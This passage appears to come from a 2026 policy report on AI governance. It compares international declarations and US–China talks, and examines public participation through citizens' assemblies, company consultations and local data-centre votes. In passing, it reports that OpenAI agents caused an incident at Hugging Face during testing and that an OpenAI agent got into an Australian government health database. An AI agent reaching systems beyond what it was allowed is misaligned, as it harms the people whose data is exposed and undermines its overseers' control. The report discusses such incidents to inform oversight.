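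The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the assumption that more access to AI is inherently desirable. It points out that the organisers put opportunities and gaps in capacity ahead of safety and human rights, and argues that this obscures which companies and investors profit when an unreliable technology spreads. This is a good objection to treating access as the whole of benefit sharing, because a health ministry that gains access to an unsafe model may be worse off. The objection is less persuasive against the governments that asked for access, since nearly all of them also asked for the means to govern AI.

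Attendance was nearly universal, but not everyone could take part equally. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, and that other participants had few chances to speak directly with governments.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, before world leaders spoke at the General Assembly, Finland and Norway published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates took part alongside European countries.

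The signatories asked for three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

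The third request goes further than anything in the summit declarations. It would make someone responsible for a task that OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits assigned to no one. The second addresses participation in practical terms, because a government that cannot test a model has to rely on someone else's assessment of its safety. The signatories were more modest about benefits. They wanted to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap" in access between countries, which would not require narrowing it.

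However, the countries that signed do not control the leading models. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories could still use access to their markets as leverage. In a statement published three days later, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to license AI systems and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026). The European Union might manage this, because companies would be reluctant to lose 450 million fairly rich customers. If Malawi shut out a company on its own, Malawians would lose the service and the company would barely be affected.

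### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, France brought together a smaller group of governments, along with companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

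OpenAI and Anthropic thus accepted international commitments that their own government had not signed. The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to install ways to shut down models that they control, even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face incident during a test, before any public release. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Governments, researchers and developers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

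The signatories came closer than earlier groups to addressing risk externality. They recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This does not commit them to passing such laws, but if they did, a Kenyan hospital might be able to recover its losses from an American developer.

The group was also more cautious than the September signatories about institutions. It welcomed their call for a body with powers of verification, but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Under its wording, developers would support independent evaluation where appropriate and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that allows little outside testing now could probably comply without changing anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group,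 thinks the declaration has no means of enforcement. CeSIA is right, because the declaration contains no deadlines or penalties and names nobody to check on the companies.

Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call signed in Paris. The other signatories were France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. The new group was technically stronger but less ambitious, which may be necessary to get companies and larger AI powers to join.

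### The positions of the United States and China

The American government has rejected international control of AI in nearly the same words since 2025. At the Security Council that September, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, which cites the administration's AI Action Plan, officials believe that international efforts tend towards burdensome regulation and foreign cultural agendas, and that China has growing influence over them. They would rather set standards by persuading other countries to use American chips, models and software.

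France called the Security Council together again on 23 September 2026, for its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Altman and Amodei both asked governments for safeguards. Kratsios answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. He invited "allies and partners" to "share in the benefits of this technology" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*), but this offer did not include participation in governing it.

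The United States does join international agreements when they protect its technology. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories aim to combat the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). This could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect the lead of the countries that already have them.

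China presents itself as the defender of universal participation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that development and security deserve equal weight, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. China supports a leading role for the UN and promotes programmes to help developing countries with technology and skills. The Next Web (2026) contrasts this with the G7's "trusted partner" framework, on which developing countries were not consulted.

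But in July 2026 China also launched its own organization outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among its 29 founding members. China offers these countries a seat, which the United States does not, but China will have more influence than countries such as Cameroon because it founded the organization, hosts its headquarters and supplies much of the technology. Members can still join initiatives led by other countries. Kazakhstan signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months after joining the Shanghai organization.

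Russia's delegate at the Security Council also supported human control of AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. Under those rules, no state could be bound against its will. The Security Council could in principle impose duties on every country, since its decisions are legally binding, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto them.

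### Talks between the two powers

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits by November and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the texts from the White House and China's State Council side by side. They match almost exactly, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about superintelligence.

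The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, by contrast, both governments publicly stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

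*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes modest talks in which officials exchange technical practices for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls and access to American models. It also recommends including technical experts in both delegations, a lesson drawn from a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. This approach makes an early breakdown less likely, but it excludes chips and model access, which are among the few things the United States could trade for Chinese restraint.

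A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a leading Chinese university, complains that China has not published a clear agenda for the talks, which lets the United States shape them, and adds that the rest of the world has a strong interest in their success. Other countries also have an interest in hearing what the two governments tell each other. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government heard about the breach only in September. A hotline between the United States and China would not have warned Australia any sooner, but the shared incident reports in the Finnish and Norwegian call might have, if the United States had taken part.

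### The three aims in each text

| Text | Who agreed to it | Avoiding catastrophe | Participation | Shared benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Warning of catastrophic harm | Cooperation with a broad range of partners | Help with skills for developing countries |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Safety as one of seven qualities | An inclusive approach, open to business and civil society | Wider access, listed first |
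| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Security in mild terms | Voluntary cooperation that respects national sovereignty | Benefits "shared by humanity" |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, thresholds and a possible institution | Expertise and evaluators in every region | No widening of the gap in access |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Two countries | Talks on risks and an incident channel | None for other countries | Talks on benefits |
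| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | Common evaluation and shutdown mechanisms | Evaluation methods more accessible across regions | AI "widely available to all", with no means specified |

Every group mentioned benefits, but none stated an amount or named who would pay. Of the three goals, participation received the weakest commitments. Signatories that addressed it offered other countries consultation, expertise or a place in a future discussion, but never a vote on whether a developer may proceed.

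The 2026 texts with fewer signatories generally contain more about danger, which again suggests that large groups avoid the subject. But the US–China agreement, which has the fewest parties, is among the vaguest. The groups that wrote most about danger in 2026 also met after a summer of incidents with AI agents. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly that September, compared with five in 2022, so a summit with New Delhi's membership might now produce a text with stronger warnings.

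### Commitments so far

A commitment, unlike a statement, requires someone to do a particular thing and lets others tell whether they have done it. By this standard, forums with wide membership have so far produced almost only statements. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Geneva meeting ended with calls for better governance, and mentions no obligation accepted by any government. The New Delhi declaration contains no obligations either. The main exception is the scientific panel, which the General Assembly voted to create and which has already delivered its first report.

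Smaller groups have done a little better at making commitments that can be checked. METR counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by March 2025, so outsiders could compare those frameworks with the promises made in Seoul. The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Declaration are also specific enough to inspect, though inspectors would need permission. Whether Washington and Beijing have a working incident channel will have a yes-or-no answer. The Council of Europe went further in 2024 by opening a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature, but it allowed governments to exempt their national security activities.

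This record does not show that large membership is the main obstacle. The American government has refused binding limits at the UN, but it has also agreed to none with China, where only one other government had to accept them. The Geneva meeting was also the first and lasted two days, while the members of the UN climate convention, which nearly every country has joined, took 18 years to agree on the 2°C limit. The Dialogue's slow start is therefore strong evidence that it will not produce a limit soon, but we can infer little from it about what the Dialogue could eventually produce.

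Governments could combine the speed of a small group with the legitimacy of a large one if a few of them negotiated first and the rest joined later. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before other countries amended and joined it. De Mooij suggests that today's coalitions and the US–China agreement might eventually come together in the UN's processes. The G20 could be an intermediate step, because it includes the United States, China and the African Union. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that G20 ministers, including China's, reached consensus on a statement in September under American leadership. It covered promoting innovation and training workers, which are much easier to agree on than limits. The United Kingdom will lead the group in 2027 and wants a single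 set of global safety standards.

This order puts the countries that join last at a disadvantage. By the time the Global Dialogue reconvenes in New York in May 2027, the larger powers may have settled the main terms, and the government of Malawi would be choosing whether to accept rules that others wrote. It could still ask for something in return for signing, but changing a text is harder once the United States and China have agreed on it. Governments that want to move quickly and still give other countries a fair hearing would have to let them comment on the draft while the two powers are still negotiating.

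## Bringing the public in

A country's seat in international talks gives its people a say only if they can influence their government. Many people live in countries without free elections, and voters elsewhere choose a party for its whole programme, of which AI is usually a small part. Some campaigners, companies and governments have therefore tried asking the public directly.

### Why people should have a say

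Bostrom and colleagues give four reasons for political participation. It brings more information into a decision, since a night nurse may notice a medical chatbot's mistakes before its developer does. It helps give everyone's interests fair weight. A committee of English speakers, for example, might never think to test a model in Chichewa, which most Malawians speak. Participation can also lead people to see a decision as legitimate, and some people value taking part for its own sake.

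The mathematician Condorcet made the argument from information precise in 1785. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of picking the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently. A majority of 101 voters will then be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The result also fails if everyone learned about the subject from the same misleading source.

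Public acceptance can matter even when experts would decide well. Allen and colleagues warn that judges who hand over more of their decisions to algorithms could weaken public confidence in the courts, even if the algorithms were more accurate than the judges. They argue for power-sharing liberalism, which treats political equality as a requirement of justice. On that view, even a benevolent committee of experts would wrong the people it excluded.

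These reasons don't settle who should be included. A common answer is the all-affected principle, that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. For frontier AI, that means nearly everyone alive. Nozick objected that if four men propose to the same woman, her answer affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote. The example shows that being affected is not enough when the decision is rightfully someone else's. But a developer has no such right to risk other people's lives, so the people at risk have a much stronger claim to a say than the suitors do.

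### What superintelligence might change

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the arguments from information and interests would still hold after superintelligence arrived. Such a system might know everything that voters could tell it. In Condorcet's example, an adviser who was right 99% of the time would do better than the 101 voters. A superintelligence might also work out what people want from their behaviour and predict how their wishes will change. Political participation could come to seem "quaint and perverse" if people's interventions only made things worse. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as an example of a norm that may need re-examining, and do not conclude that people should lose their say.

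The doubt does not apply to the decision whether to build superintelligence, because people have to make that decision before any such adviser exists. Even once one exists, the doubt is weaker than it looks. A machine could measure exactly how much old people want a cure soon and how much young people want to wait, but the measurements would not determine how much weight each group should get. People would also need a way to check that the machine was reporting their wishes honestly. Elections let people remove those who govern badly, a reason for participation that Bostrom and colleagues leave out.

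They raise a related problem about consent. A "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, would make it easy to obtain a yes vote that meant nothing. They suggest that consent might count only if people had a qualified AI adviser of their own. Organisers of public consultations on AI would then have to choose very carefully who supplies the advice.

Participation is also missing from their list of what they want from decision-making. They ask for wisdom, technical understanding, speed, decisiveness, and the ability to adapt laws and norms to new circumstances. A wise, quick and flexible dictator could satisfy all of these. They define wisdom as reliably getting the most important things roughly right, but people disagree about who has it, and a dictator who turns out to be a bad choice is hard to replace.

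Speed is the hardest of these to reconcile with public deliberation. France's citizens' convention on climate took almost nine months. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the tasks that AI agents can complete would become almost six times as long in that time. But Bostrom and colleagues would also accept slowing AI development enough for slower decisions to work. A pause for safety research could also give the public time to deliberate.

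### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that hears evidence on an issue and recommends policy. One met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025 to consider AI. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records each stage of the assembly.

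The organisers first wrote to 7,000 people aged 16 or over, whose addresses the Swiss statistical office had drawn at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them offered to attend for four days. The volunteers were about 2.5% of the people invited, so they were probably unusual in ways that nobody measured.

The organisers then balanced the group. A simple random sample of 40 has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, as 49% had a higher education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and a smaller share were on the political right. The organisers gave each volunteer a different chance of selection to bring the final group closer to their targets for age, sex, education and politics. They replaced anyone who dropped out in the same way. Of the 40 people who took part, 37.5%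 had a higher education, so the balancing more than corrected the original imbalance in education.

A professor from the EPFL AI Center then explained to members how AI works, two members of parliament discussed regulation, and a specialist from a Swiss technology-policy group joined the professor for questions on the second day. Members spent most of the remaining time deliberating. They worked in small groups with trained facilitators, reduced eight clusters of issues to five, and set objectives for each. On the last day they edited their recommendations together on a large screen and settled disagreements by vote.

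The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. Members also asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient, which is awkward because EPFL had organised the assembly, paid part of its costs and supplied its main expert. Members also viewed AI more favourably by the end. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may well have been right, but people who have heard mainly from one source can't easily notice what it left out.

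An assembly should end with an official response from the people with power to act, explaining which proposals they will adopt and why they reject the rest. The Swiss members got no promise of such a response, only EPFL's commitment to publicise their proposals and explore how others might use them.

### Climate assemblies in France and worldwide

President Emmanuel Macron set up France's climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. Organisers telephoned randomly generated numbers and chose 150 people, balanced by sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of area. Their task was to find socially just ways to cut France's emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, they questioned experts and wrote 149 proposals, which lawyers helped turn into legal text.

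Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a 4% tax on large dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, and only a few routes closed. Macron also dropped a planned referendum on putting the environment into the constitution after the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

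The French environmental news site Reporterre counted only about a tenth of the proposals as adopted without being weakened. The government's own count was much higher because it included partial measures. When the convention's members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. The convention had much less influence than Macron had promised, but France has a law on short flights that ministers would probably not have proposed themselves.

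The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to do the same for the whole world. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 locations, and local groups recruited candidates near each one. A second lottery picked 100 members, balanced by sex, age, education and views on climate change. China and India had eighteen members each. The members met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks, with interpreters. At the UN climate summit in Glasgow, they presented a declaration calling for enforceable environmental rights and a fair sharing of the burden of cutting emissions.

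The assembly had no formal role at the summit, and no government had promised to respond to it. It showed that organisers can gather a rough cross-section of humanity, many of them poor, for a serious discussion. But it had only one member for every 79 million people, so a country the size of Malawi would on average have a member in one assembly out of four.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a more general objection. Members of an assembly change their minds because they have heard the evidence, but the rest of the public has not heard it and may see no reason to accept the result. Ireland addressed this by following an assembly with a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, which surprised many politicians. Parliament then put the necessary constitutional change to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved it in 2018. However, the country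 had debated abortion for decades, and few voters know as much about AI training runs.

### Public input into AI models

When AI companies have consulted the public, they have mostly asked how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a language model. Participants voted on short statements in an online tool called Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, kept those with broad support across different groups of voters, and turned them into a list of principles.

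About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own principles after the experiment, but in 2024 it added one from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

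Meta has used deliberative polls instead. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that an ordinary poll gives only a broad indication of how people may judge a proposal. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, considers arguments on both sides, discusses them in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. In Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a poll of more than 700 people about the state's future, Stanford researchers also used two control groups. Only one of these groups watched the video briefing, so they could separate the effect of the information from the effect of the discussion.

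The same Stanford laboratory ran a poll with Meta in 2023, asking 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should treat their users. Participants generally accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to tailor its answers, as long as users knew. In November 2025 the laboratory held a joint forum for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, in which about 500 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling medical or financial matters. The companies had agreed to consider the results but had not agreed to follow them.

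OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a simpler exercise, in which the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. The survey directly affected the company's rules, but OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

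All these exercises concerned the behavior and limits of a product that the company had already decided to build. People who would prefer that nobody build the next model had no way to influence whether it was built.

### California's consultation

A state can ask wider questions than a company. In May 2026 California opened its digital democracy programme, Engaged California, to every resident. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out two phases. Anyone could first answer questions about AI and work and suggest what the government should do. A smaller group, chosen to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss the ideas in live forums. According to *California wants to hear from you on AI*, from the state's Office of Data and Innovation, officials would choose the forum members by lottery from people who had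 signed up. The Swiss method of writing to people at random is better, because a lottery among volunteers does not correct for who volunteers.

The state published its findings in October. The most support went to holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Officials said the recommendations would help guide policy.

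Five weeks later the governor's office released proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. These proposals fit well with what residents had asked for. But the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) credits advice from four named experts and the state's emergency office, and presents the proposals as a response to recent incidents with AI models. The state might have proposed the same measures without consulting the public.

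Open online consultations are also easy to flood with fake comments. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make such comments easier to write and harder to spot. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore argues that the legitimacy of programmes like Engaged California depends on participants trusting that real people's views shape the conclusions. In-person assemblies largely avoid this problem.

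### A world assembly on the pace of AI

Some campaigners want assemblies to take up larger questions. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) covers recommendations for the Scottish and British governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants local assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation to be part of international AI governance, and has sent the UN suggestions for the next Global Dialogue.

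The most ambitious proposal is a worldwide assembly, independent of developers and governments, that would help set the speed of AI development. Landemore, a political scientist, and Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will settle for a hare.

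Landemore and Tang argue that developers need assurance more than coercion. Suppose a developer values a shared slowdown at 10, slowing down alone at 0, and racing at 4 whatever its rival does. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. Independent evaluators could check what each company is doing, but rivals may not trust evaluators whom the company brought in and who use its own definition of acceptable risk. An assembly representing humanity could be a witness that all sides believe.

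The argument depends on the assumed payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 12, racing would be better for the developer whatever its rival did, and a witness would not change that. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead which might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. A government that sees little danger, or expects a decisive military advantage, would disagree. Members chosen by lottery also couldn't inspect a data centre, so they would depend on the evaluators' reports. They would be more useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, a judgement technical experts have no special right to make for everyone else.

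Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, and American officials would suspect this. The Global Assembly managed to recruit members in China, but neither China nor the United States had anything to lose from its declaration.

### Votes on data centres

Unlike an assembly, a referendum lets every voter decide, and the result can be binding. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

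| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month pause | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other permission for data centres | 6 | Rejected |
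| Review requirement (Harwood) | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of the 40 results were advisory, but the others were legally binding. Some of these also give residents a lasting role. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water a day. Monterey Park, California, has a citywide ban that only another public vote can lift. The ban passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

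The results are weak evidence of what voters think of superintelligence, because a resident who fears human extinction and one who dislikes the noise of cooling fans would both have voted for a ban. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure.

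Voters can decide what happens to their own land, water and tax money, which they understand better than a distant regulator does, but not what a company trains in the next county. The United States has about 19,500 incorporated cities, towns and villages, so a developer turned away from a few dozen can ask many others. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) makes a similar point, that city restrictions carry less weight than a state ban or a national pause. Developers may also choose places where citizens cannot force a vote. MultiState, a consultancy, counts 23 states that let citizens put their own measures on the ballot.

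Votes can also come too late. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents voted two to one to restrict the city's use of tax incentives while construction of a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle was already under way. Business groups then challenged the result in court, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers*.

*AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warns that local bans could still have a substantial effect on AI capacity if they succeed widely. A few thousand Ohioans would then be deciding for people in Malawi, who might want more AI or less. Under the all-affected principle, a town's voters are the right people to decide about a noisy building, but they are far too small a group to decide about a technology that could harm or help everyone.

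### Telling influence from display

Critics of public consultation say that it can be used to legitimize decisions that companies and governments have already made. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of participation, with forms of manipulation at the bottom, informing and consulting people in the middle, and real power at the top. She called the middle rungs tokenism because officials could listen to people and then ignore them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that AI governance does not reach even those middle rungs, since a handful of executives and officials make the important choices in private. Austin wants any system of governance to be at least representative, transparent and accountable. A company could satisfy the first two by surveying a representative sample and publishing the answers, yet still not be accountable for what it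 did next.

One reply is that a little influence is better than none. People with disabilities may be better off because Anthropic adopted one principle, even though it kept control of the rest. Consultation also creates a record that others can use. The French members' low marks embarrassed the government because Macron's promises were public. Both points are fair, but neither answers the charge that consultation can make matters worse. A company that has surveyed the public about its chatbot's tone can tell legislators that it already listens to people, which may make a law seem less necessary.

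Another reply is that consultations should be advisory. French voters had elected their parliament but not the 150 members of the convention, so parliament was entitled to disagree. This is a good reason not to make an assembly's proposals binding on an elected legislature. It is a much weaker reason for a company to ignore the public, because the public did not elect the company either.

The best test of a public consultation is whether what people said changed the decision. To allow outsiders to check this, the body in charge should publish its plan before the consultation starts, state which parts are open to change, and promise a reasoned answer to each recommendation by a fixed date. Outsiders can then compare the plan with the decision. The body could cheat by publishing a bad plan that it always meant to improve. An unchanged plan does not prove that the consultation was for display,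 because people may have agreed with it. When the plan is unchanged, the written reasons and the treatment of those who disagreed are better evidence.

| Exercise | Promise beforehand | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| French climate convention | Proposals to go forward "without filter" | Several laws, many of them weaker than proposed |
| Global Assembly | None from any government | None |
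| Anthropic's public principles | None to adopt them | One principle added for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's survey | None to adopt the majority view | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Swiss assembly on AI | Publicity for the proposals | None so far |
| Engaged California | Findings to help guide policy | Similar proposals followed, but the cause is unclear |
| Binding data-centre votes | Legal force | Bans, pauses and refused permissions |

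Team Mirai, a Japanese political party with seats in parliament, connects public input to power in another way. Citizens tell the party about problems through an AI chatbot, and the party tries to turn their concerns into law, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). Voters who think the party ignores them can choose another at the next election, whereas customers who stop using a chatbot because they think the company has ignored them are still exposed to the risk from AI.

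For frontier AI, a developer could pass the test by promising not to train a model beyond an agreed capability threshold until a citizens' assembly had heard from independent evaluators and approved. Developers could afford to try this. France's convention cost about €5.4 million, roughly a thousandth of the price of the $6 billion data centre whose supporters on the city council of Festus, Missouri, lost their seats in 2026. The difficulty is that the developer would have to accept a refusal, and no company that has consulted the public has offered to do that.

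## Risk or opportunity: what framing does to public support

Anyone who asks the public about AI has to describe it first, and the description may affect the answer. A citizens' assembly, for example, could begin with the chance that AI ends human life or the chance that it cures cancer. Campaigners disagree about which framing wins more support for governing AI. Researchers have studied the same question in climate policy for longer and with far more participants.

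### How a framing experiment works

Researchers assign people at random to read different messages. A control group reads nothing, or something irrelevant. Everyone then answers the same questions or gets the same chance to act. Since only chance decided who read what, the groups should be similar in age, politics and everything else, so researchers can estimate the effect of a message by subtraction:

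effect = average after reading the message − average in the control group

If 62% of people who read about AI's dangers support mandatory testing, compared with 60% of the control group, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. But with 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 points. Each group would need about 5,000 people to reduce that margin to 2 points.

To find out whether talk of opportunity works better than talk of risk, researchers have to compare the two directly. Testing each one separately shows only whether it is better than saying nothing.

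Even a clear effect on attitudes may not lead to action. Participants usually answer within minutes, before they forget the message or hear the other side, and agreeing commits them to nothing. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested climate messages on 31,324 Americans. In the control group, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 22% reported signing up for a climate organisation's newsletter, which takes much less effort. The researchers contacted participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell whether the effects had lasted.

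### The side benefits of climate action

Cutting emissions can also bring cleaner air and new jobs. If people care more about these than about the climate, campaigners might do better to emphasise them. *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain et al., 2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Those who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act, however important they thought climate change was. But this is a correlation, and people may expect these benefits because they already want climate action. The survey is therefore weak evidence that advertising the benefits would change anyone's behaviour.

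*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with almost 1,700 Americans. Participants read a case for climate policy based on reducing climate risk, helping the economy, building better communities or improving health. The last three arguments did no better than the climate-risk argument at increasing support for policy or willingness to act. Among people who doubted that climate change was serious, some of the three seemed to reduce support, though this could have been chance.

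Bernauer and McGrath think most people have already heard so many competing arguments about climate change that one more short text makes little difference. They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, since money and attention spent on an unproven message would leave less for the established one. However, their sample for each message was small enough that they could have missed an effect of two or three points.

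Messages about health have done better in some tests. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a 2026 review, covers five experiments that compared a health message about climate with an unrelated message or none. In four of them, people who read the health message supported climate policy more. This is compatible with Bernauer and McGrath's result, because they compared health messages with messages about climate risk. In another study in the review, 7,500 adults chose which of two messages made them more supportive, and they chose health messages more often than messages about the environment, the economy or migration. However, people can't always tell which messages persuade them.

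Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) compared good and bad futures more directly in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group. Some imagined suffering in a future that climate action could have prevented, while others imagined enjoying a future it had made possible. Imagining the bad future increased intentions to act more than any other exercise, and imagining the good one had no clear effect. But listing the personal benefits of greener habits over the next six months, such as better health or savings, also increased intentions. People may respond better to personal gains they can expect soon than to a pleasant picture of the world.

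### Alarm, sharing and effort

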